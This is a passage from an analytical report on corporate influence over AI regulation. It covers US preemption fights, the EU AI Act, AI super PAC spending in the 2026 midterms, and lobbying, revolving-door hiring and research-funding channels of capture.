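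The vote clearly defeated the moratorium, even though the president's party had proposed it and its supporters were well funded. State attorneys general and governors of both parties had organised against it, along with children's safety groups. Amodei also opposed it, calling a ten-year ban too blunt. In the Grossman and Helpman model, an organised rival raises the price of a favour, and the moratorium had many organised opponents. It would also have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, a fault that lobbyists could not easily fix.

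Supporters tried again that winter with the annual defence bill, but this failed too, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Within days, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out that an order cannot repeal a state law.

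Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's donations to Trump, including to his inauguration, produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. The order is consistent with that claim, but it could have other explanations. Trump and his advisers repeatedly said that a patchwork of state laws would help China win the AI race, and they may well have believed it. Some of the same companies had supported the moratorium in Congress, where it failed, so the White House's own convictions may explain why it acted when Congress did not.

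In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law covering decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. Butler's group complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits resemble the threats in Chamon and Kaplan's model, which influence a politician without having to be carried out. But Colorado might have changed the law anyway, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about it on the day he signed it and the state had already postponed it once.

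In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a new preemption proposal. The draft combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year limit on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal proposal yet on frontier safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

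The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State laws on child protection, among others, would survive. In one respect it is stricter than the laws of California and New York, because under the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), stealing a model's weights is a reportable incident whether or not anyone has been hurt. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)

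*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one, which is known as floor preemption. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Floor preemption would still give companies a common minimum standard, but it would not free them from the strictest states' laws, which is what made preemption so valuable to some of them.

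The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. As of December 2026, the campaign has produced an order, a lawsuit and this proposed statement, but no statute.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act was a partial defeat for the companies that wanted general-purpose models left out of it. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The French developer Mistral had lobbied for this, but France and Germany already wanted it because each hoped to build up a national AI company. The final Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding duties for all general-purpose models, with lighter ones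 for many open-source models. It also requires testing and incident reports for the models trained with the most computing power.

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which companies, academics and civil society groups helped to draft. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has to show that it complies in some other way. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Successive drafts that move towards one side are better evidence of influence than a weak final text. Still, some companies wanted more than they got. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the finished code in the summer of 2025, but Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act.

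That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The European Commission refused. In November it proposed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and credit, by up to 16 months, to December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices would be delayed by a year, to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, as originally planned.

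The delay gave companies much of what they had asked for, but it also had a practical reason. Companies are supposed to show that they comply by meeting technical standards, and the bodies writing those standards were well behind schedule. Industry staff sit on those bodies, so lobbying and the late standards are not completely separate explanations. The Commission was also worried about Europe falling behind the United States and China. People refused a job or a loan by a faulty system will wait longer for protection, while companies will not yet have to follow rules that nobody has explained in detail.

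### Are safety-minded companies trying to keep rivals out?

All of these gains weakened or delayed rules. Yet some investors and White House officials accuse AI companies of the opposite, using regulation to keep new competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that were hurting start-ups.

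The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists", published 40 years earlier. In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws shut the legal shops. The Baptists' respectable argument let politicians help the bootleggers without appearing to. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are company heads who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals.

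Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers" idea explains how a self-interested company could get a strict law with little effort, because somebody else has already made the public case for it. It does not help identify which companies are self-interested, and one firm can be both Baptist and bootlegger. The idea applies equally well to the campaign for lighter rules, which people support out of sincere worry about China or stifling innovation, and which would save some companies money. Economists use the phrase to describe coalitions and have not established it as a general law of how regulation arises.

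The companies are divided over state laws. OpenAI and Meta argued against separate state rules, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, according to San Francisco Public Press, spent $200,000 lobbying on it. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on them. Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, but his company later sued Colorado. The companies are also divided in elections, where money linked to Anthropic and to OpenAI has gone to opposite sides.

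Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million, to spare start-ups. The laws enacted in California and New York did place their main duties on developers above that line. A company just over it would pay at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue. Publishing a safety plan also costs money, but a company of that size could almost certainly afford it. These laws therefore do not amount to regulatory capture that keeps new companies out of the market.

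The rewriting of the RAISE Act is further evidence against the charge that incumbents use regulation to shut out competitors. The original bill would have covered a developer that built its model cheaply by distilling someone else's, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did. Incumbents trying to shut out cheap competitors, as the railways did with trucks, would have wanted to keep that clause, but the rewrite removed it. Opponents of regulation had sought the rewrite partly by warning that state laws would help China.

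A company can still gain from such laws without barring newcomers. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, presents SB 53 as creating a level playing field by making companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. Large rivals that do not keep such commitments would have to catch up, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected large firms of seeking this advantage. It would give Anthropic a commercial reason to support the law, but the cost falls on companies such as Meta and xAI, and customers can still choose from the same number of firms.

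Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer is, for much the same reason that it is a poor measure of political power. A start-up might raise $3 billion from investors and spend $600 million of it on computing to train a frontier model before selling anything. The original RAISE Act would have covered that start-up. The amended version exempts it from the main duties until its sales pass $500 million, although its model could be as dangerous as any on the market. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines spending on AI development, which would let Congress classify developers by how much they spend on their models.

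The thresholds answer the charge only under current laws. A legislature could lower them later, or let compulsory audits become expensive enough to matter to smaller firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other industries would also try to influence a central AI regulator. Lawyers, hospitals and media companies have reason to want rules that slow AI down, because those rules would protect them from AI companies.

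### Counting influence in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to look beyond any single law. They listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture, in five categories, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They chose 25 of the articles at random from a collection that researchers had built by sharing news about regulation. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To select these reports, they filtered more than 24,000 search results by outlet, headline words and relevance, then sampled from each period.

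Two people read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The pairs then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. The final count was 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none.

The largest category was influence over public debate and knowledge, which includes exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its risks. The second largest was what Birhane and colleagues call "elusion of law". Coders found companies disregarding existing laws in 17% of articles and misinterpreting them in 14%, often on copyright or privacy. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

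Such a count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. Lobbyists were presumably no less active during the months the Reuters sample covers. A reporter at a summit can hear what chief executives say on stage, but cannot observe a private meeting about the definition of an incident. The changes to SB 53 and the RAISE Act were made largely in private talks of that kind.

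Many of the 249 instances would not be capture as defined here, because the coding did not require that a rule had changed or that the public had lost by it. A company can break copyright law, for example, without influencing lawmakers. The study also gives failed and successful campaigns the same weight, so an article about the Senate's 99-to-1 vote could add as much to the total as one about the SB 1047 veto. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show a causal effect on regulation. They still describe capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than a count of news reports can support.

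## When does election spending fail to buy influence?

In the 2024 US elections, the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $100 million through a super PAC called Fairshake. Its ads attacked the industry's critics and praised its allies on subjects voters already cared about, such as immigration, inflation and healthcare, rather than on cryptocurrency. The most famous target was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat. White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake took credit almost immediately. But Donald Trump carried Ohio easily that year, so Brown might have lost anyway.

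Fairshake had a more impressive effect on members of Congress it never spent against. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, said in 2025 that members who had wanted to restrict crypto went quiet after the election, until hardly any opponents were left in either party. That is an exaggeration, since Senator Elizabeth Warren, for one, kept criticizing crypto. AI investors and executives had recently announced more than $100 million for their own super PACs when Eth wrote, and he expected AI money to gain similar influence over Congress. He thought a few legislators would still champion regulation, but most would avoid the subject, and party leaders who needed donors for close races would have reason to hold bills back.

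His argument depended on voters not deciding their vote on AI. Suppose that most people in a district want an AI safety bill, but supporting it would gain their representative only one vote in a hundred. If the industry responded with ads about crime that lost her three, she would do better to drop the bill. If supporting it gained her five, she would do better to back it despite the ads. These figures are invented, but they show why donors can defeat a popular policy.

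One sceptical reader of Eth's asked why other industries don't spend $100 million if it buys this much influence, which is a version of Tullock's puzzle. Another suggested that Fairshake's staff were unusually good at politics, in which case money alone would not repeat their success. The AI donors seem to have thought of this, because their super PAC shared some of Fairshake's staff and advisers as well as its funders.

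### Two networks of AI donors

That super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Both accept some regulation, including protections for children, but they disagree most sharply over preempting state laws.

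Anthropic's $40 million went to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the second network. When Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February 2026, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. This restriction has limited effect, because a nonprofit that pays its staff with Anthropic's gift can spend other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action gave money to a committee supporting Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to Public First.

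More opponents began giving because they remembered Fairshake. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates who favour regulation, though that total probably overlaps with Public First's spending. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising because he didn't want a repeat of 2024. Leading the Future had therefore helped to bring in a rival donor, and such rivals make influence more expensive to buy.

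### The race in New York

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Stan puts the spending on his race slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

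Bores' defeat gained Leading the Future little, because the seat's likely vote on AI hardly changed. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is not neutral, and $15 million of support must have helped Bores as well. Still, Bores' side spent more and lost, which is poor evidence that money decided the race.

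Other primaries were quieter than the fight over Bores. In Texas, the network's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a candidate for the House. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). Fairshake used the same method. The ad attracted far less attention than the spending against Bores, and Gober won the nomination.

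### What happened in November

By midsummer Leading the Future still had more than $31 million, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might lie ahead, but it did not come. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

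Its most expensive competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Of the $250 million that crypto and AI super PACs spent on the election, about $170 million was crypto money and only $79 million was AI money, including the spending of both AI networks. Many reports combine the two industries when they say that the super PACs lost most of the races that mattered. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts $74.7 million from the two industries on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, which Brown won to return to the Senate. The AI money in the nine losses White lists comes to only about $7 million, and some of it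 came from Public First. The crypto industry spent heavily in November and lost, but the AI networks had mostly stopped spending by then.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". It had spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, but it had also put $960,000 into the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who lost. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most of the Republicans supported by either network in the closest races lost.

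Leading the Future had set itself a different standard in October. It told Axios that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about it should be building a broad coalition. By then it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. By that standard, supporting a candidate who is already likely to win is worthwhile if the candidate remembers the donation. Fairshake makes a cruder case for its spending, that its candidates won 86 of the 93 races it entered. White shows that this means little, because Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less confident than either network. He said in October, before any votes had been counted, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

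### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offered a general explanation for results like these in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He found that company managers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan usually got the rules they wanted on hostile takeovers. Hardly any voters cared about takeover law, so politicians left it to people who seemed to understand it. Managers could rely on lobbying, on their reputation for expertise and on journalists who repeated their way of describing the problem. They found it harder to get their way on executive pay, because it made voters angry. In Culpepper's theory, business has the advantage when salience is low and loses much of it when voters start paying attention, because politicians can then win votes by opposing business.

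Eth's condition is nearly the same idea, applied to donors. The theory may also explain why the AI networks did worse than Fairshake had in 2024. Quiet politics works when voters aren't paying attention, and super PAC spending can draw their attention. Fairshake avoided this problem because few voters had strong feelings about crypto, but Leading the Future's attack on Bores became a national story about AI companies trying to choose a congressman. Axios concluded in June that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

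Data centres probably did much more to make AI visible. Democrats in more than 130 federal and state governors' races ran ads attacking technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Brown's ads called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

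### Did people vote on AI?

In both the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76% of voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked 47 local measures on the November ballot. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with a median vote of about 77%.

But people can dislike data centres without voting on the issue. Lundry compares several attempts to measure how much data centres affected people's votes for candidates. One is a TrueDot survey that OpenAI paid for. TrueDot split its respondents at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all.

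| Survey | What voters had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot, first half | How much data centres influenced their vote | 57% said "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, second half | Whether data centres influenced it at all, then how much | 33% said they did |
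| TrueDot, all | The most important issue in their vote | 3% chose data centres |

Most of the difference between these results comes from the questions. Only 23 points of NBC's 56% were people who called the issue crucial, which is close to the AP figure. TrueDot's experiment suggests that many people will say an issue mattered somewhat when the question assumes that it did. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but that does not easily explain a difference between randomly split groups in the same survey. Data centres mattered to a sizeable minority, well behind government corruption and the cost of living, which about nine in ten of NBC's respondents called crucial or major.

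Party loyalty was stronger still. In the CBS poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a local data centre, yet Republicans voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

It also matters which part of AI policy voters noticed. When TrueDot asked people what worried them about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills and 15% named harms from AI. A person who votes against a candidate over high power bills has not expressed a view on safety testing. Even on data centres, voters cared less as the question became more procedural. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 81% when the ballot asked people whether they wanted data centres, but 51% in five measures that only changed the approval process for large projects and never used the words "data center". Most rules for frontier developers are similarly procedural,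 so questions such as what counts as a reportable incident may have drawn little public attention in 2026, even though the siting of data centres became a prominent political issue that year.

### A wave, and better candidates

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve AI, is that 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and flipped at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where they had not won a Senate race since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Almost any donor who backed Republicans in close races would have spent money on losing candidates. Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races (Gioino, 2026, *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*).

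Technology companies prefer this account. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple helped set up, told reporters not to confuse "an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate" (Landymore, 2026, *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*). He added that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed bans on data centres had won more often than those who supported them. That counts against the idea that a ban was a winning policy everywhere, but it proves little unless the two groups ran in equally difficult states.

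Candidates made some difference too. The Bench claims in *Election Night 2026* (2026) that Democrats it recruited did better than others in similar places, including in the Kansas and Texas Senate races. In *RFS feel-good update (11/9)* (2026), Litman, whose group also recruits Democrats, credits good candidates for the win in South Carolina. Both groups are praising their own work, but if they are right, Graham lost partly because she had a strong opponent.

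The wave explains the losses in November better than opposition to AI does. In the closest races, most Republicans with AI money lost, even though the two networks backing them wanted different things from regulation. But the wave doesn't explain why the AI networks had already pulled back from contested races. The people Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become, which fits Culpepper's theory. A candidate gains little from an ad if her opponent can tell voters who paid for it. It would help to know whether Republicans with AI money lost more ground than those without it in similar seats, but with so few contested races, the answer would be uncertain.

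### What a lost race leaves unsettled

Election results show whether a donor's candidates won, but not whether the donor gained influence. Fairshake had its greatest success with members of Congress it never attacked, who don't appear in any list of its wins and losses. Fear of Leading the Future may likewise have helped to weaken the RAISE Act six months before the New York primary. Chamon and Kaplan's theory of threats also predicts that a group will give mainly to safe winners and keep the rest of its money in reserve, which is roughly what Leading the Future did in the autumn.

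Threats work only if legislators believe them, though, and these now look less believable. In 2024 the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase boasted that opposing crypto was a good way to end a career, but two years later Brown won despite $64 million of opposing crypto money. White argues that the industry's leverage depended on fear, and that legislators now have much less to fear. This probably applies more to general elections than to primaries, where fewer people vote and party loyalty cannot settle the result. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill might also notice that the last one who became famous for doing so faced $8.1 million of attacks and lost.

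The AI networks' restraint is more informative than their defeats. They had money left and billions of dollars at stake, but chose not to spend much where voters were paying attention. They thought either that the price (C) had risen above what they could gain (V) or that no sum would work. Both possibilities count against the idea that influence over AI policy is always cheap. They also fit the claim that a company's revenue is a poor guide to what it can obtain, since the donors' resources had not shrunk.

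The votes of the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will be better evidence of whether the spending bought influence than the election results. Mathis (2026) reports in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* that the industry expects Democrats to question executives in committee and try to undo Republican efforts to block state AI laws. A week after the election, the Republican senator Josh Hawley backed a national moratorium on data centres. But Democrats will not have 60 Senate seats, so 41 senators can still stop a bill. Donors who want to block regulation need to keep only that many on their side, while donors who want Congress to override state AI laws need 60, including a good number of Democrats.

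Members voting on a data-centre moratorium will know that voters are watching, and most donors will struggle to sway them. Committee votes on outside audits or on the definition of a reportable incident would be a better test of influence. Researchers could compare the votes of members who received AI money with those of similar members who did not. They could also watch members whom neither network has ever helped or attacked. If those members drop bills they used to support, though their voters' views have not changed, Leading the Future may have bought more influence than its election results suggest.

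## How do expertise, hiring and research funding sway officials?

Donors try to influence legislators by helping or threatening their careers. A company can also influence officials who expect nothing from it, by doing some of their work, supplying what they read or hiring people they trust. Counts of political spending miss much of this influence.

### Free staff work

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by legislators' shortage of time. A member of Congress cares about many issues and has few staff, whereas a lobbyist specialises in one or two issues. The lobbyist helps with amendments, speeches and counting likely votes, so the member gets further with something she already wanted to do.

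Suppose, with invented figures, that a member's staff have 40 hours a week for legislation and spend 10 on AI and 30 on housing. If a lobbyist takes over 10 hours of the AI work and the office divides the time it saves in the old proportions, AI gains only 2.5 hours. If the lobbyist instead offers an hour of work for every hour the staff spend on AI, the member might move 5 hours from housing to AI to get more of this help, even though she hasn't changed her mind about either subject. AI then gets 15 hours from her staff and 15 from the lobbyist, three times the original 10.

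Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is more like the second offer, which they call a matching grant. If they are right, we would expect lobbyists to concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those with procedural power, such as committee chairs. We would also expect public interest groups with no campaign money to get meetings, as they do in practice, because they too can offer research and labour. Lobbyists would try to change minds mainly before a close public vote, and only among members with weak views.

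This is one reason C can be low. The member supplies her authority and her own staff's time, so the company pays for only part of the work. The company may also gain little, if she would have done nearly as much without help. The main losers are people whose issues drop down her list because they can't afford a lobbyist. Hall and Deardorff point out that representation can suffer in this way without any legislator acting corruptly. A researcher who looked only for changed votes would miss this harm.

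### More information than anyone can read

A legislator can ignore a lobbyist's report, but a US agency that proposes a rule must generally invite public comments and consider them. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) argues that this duty allows well-funded groups to dominate a rule by sending more technical material than anyone else can handle. They write letters, hold meetings, file long comments and petition the agency to reconsider, and the law doesn't require them to condense any of it. Groups with less money can't keep up and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from one side.

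Wagner calls this information capture. She says it can happen even when officials are determined to resist, or when the company is only being thorough. Carpenter and Moss would not count the second case as capture, because their definition requires the industry to intend the shift in policy.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* examined air pollution standards that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set for more than 100 industries. Before the agency published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with it per rule, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. Industry then filed about 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%. Changes after the comment period favoured industry by four to one. Some of this imbalance is legitimate, since an agency has to ask factories about their emissions in order to regulate them. Industry may also have had more real errors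 to point out. But with so few contacts from public interest groups, officials had little help in judging whether a change corrected an error or simply gave industry what it wanted.

Business comments also seem to have more effect than others. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that businesses influenced the final rules and other commenters did not, and that business had more influence when it filed a larger share of the comments. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) found a similar pattern at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews draft rules. In a sample of more than 1,500 rules, changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did.

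### Who brings evidence about AI

If AI companies were capturing agencies by supplying technical information, we might expect their comments to contain more of it than other people's. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this using comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from 10 agencies. The researchers removed short comments, near-duplicates and supplementary attachments, which reduced the sample from 13,698 comments to 2,664. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers sorted these into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

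Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with more than nine in a university or civil society comment of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the groups that represent them.

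Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half did so at least once, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. When universities cited research articles, 40% of the citations were to their own work, compared with 16% for businesses. Nearly two-thirds of the articles that businesses cited by their own staff had not been peer reviewed, but that figure is based on only 117 citations.

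Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone. This result counts against the idea that AI companies overwhelm agencies with research, but it is a weak test of Wagner's argument because she was concerned about the volume of information, while the study compared comments of equal length and left out attachments. The study also didn't cover private meetings or measure effects on the final rules.

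A comment can also be valuable to an agency without citing anything. If a developer writes that a proposed test would take its engineers six months, there may be no published source to cite, and nobody outside the company can check the claim. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned companies withholding or selecting information far more often than flooding officials with it. Companies that train AI models seem to benefit more when officials have too little information than when they have too much, though AI tools that write comments could change that.

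### Hiring people who know the right people

Companies often hire former officials to lobby their old colleagues. These lobbyists tend to say clients pay for their knowledge of policy, while critics say clients pay for their contacts. It is hard to tell who is right, because the lobbyists usually have both.

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measures how much lobbyists' income depends on their contacts rather than their knowledge. When a US senator left office, the income of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior. These lobbyists still knew just as much about policy but had lost a contact in power, which suggests that clients weren't paying only for knowledge. An earlier summary of the work, *The Power of K Street*, puts the average loss at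 about $177,000 a year for lobbyists who had worked for members of either chamber.

The other 76% of the income may reflect expertise, but some of it may also come from contacts with people who are still in office, so 24% is probably a low estimate of what contacts are worth. Clients evidently value access, and $177,000 is tiny compared with what an AI rule may be worth to a large developer. But clients are paying for a connection, which doesn't guarantee a change in policy.

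AI companies use these connections. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, now heads AI policy at a law firm that represents OpenAI. Stewart Jeffries spent seven years as an antitrust lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee and later worked for Google. His lobbying firm now represents Google, Amazon and Meta. The industry's opponents use such connections too. Bob Goodlatte, who once chaired the Judiciary Committee, lobbies on AI for Disney and for book publishers.

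Several former officials have taken roles at AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, after the institute signed an agreement to test the company's models. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's equivalent institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026.

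People have also moved from industry into government. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, a former executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, became the president's chief science adviser. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. That June the US Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time officers, and they kept their company jobs.

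Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against state AI laws before the White House issued its order attacking them in December 2025. That doesn't show that Krishnan did his old firm a favour, because a president who already wanted light regulation would tend to choose advisers who agreed with him, much as lobbyists choose allies in Congress. Moves from government into industry are just as hard to interpret. An official may go easy on a company in the hope of a job, or may impress it by being tough and competent.

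Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024. One predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, because they would have so many connections. Most of the US laws on frontier AI have passed since then, so that prediction can now be tested. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) point out that research on lobbying has largely neglected the value of insider expertise in agencies, so agencies need particular attention.

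### Seeing the world as the industry does

Officials can also come to favour an industry without any prospect of a job there. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the legal scholar James Kwak tried to explain why US regulators had been so relaxed about banks before 2008. He argued that the banks had persuaded regulators that deregulation was good for the public, and that some of their persuasiveness had little to do with the quality of their arguments. In what he called cultural capture, regulators are more open to people they see as members of their own group, regard as successful or clever, or meet socially.

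In AI, status seems to matter most. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives dismissing outside critics as out of date, claiming that only people who build AI understand it. None thought that regulators identified with the AI industry as bank regulators had with finance. But that kind of identification takes time to develop, and the interviews took place before any agency had spent years supervising AI developers.

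Kwak (2016) admits in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that cultural capture is hard to prove. Any regulatory decision has several possible causes, and there is little data on officials' friendships. An official who agrees with a company may admire its chief executive, or may simply find its argument convincing. Critics can therefore abuse the theory to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. C is also almost impossible to calculate, because the company acquired its prestige by selling products.

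### Paying for research and advocacy

An official who distrusts a company may turn to a charity or a university for a second opinion, but the company may be funding that too. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched the tax records of large US companies' charitable foundations with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. In the year after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. Its comment was also worded more like the company's than other nonprofits' comments were.

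Companies may give to nonprofits that already share their interests. To account for this, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit across years. The two were still more likely to comment on the same rule just after a grant, and their comments were more similar in wording.

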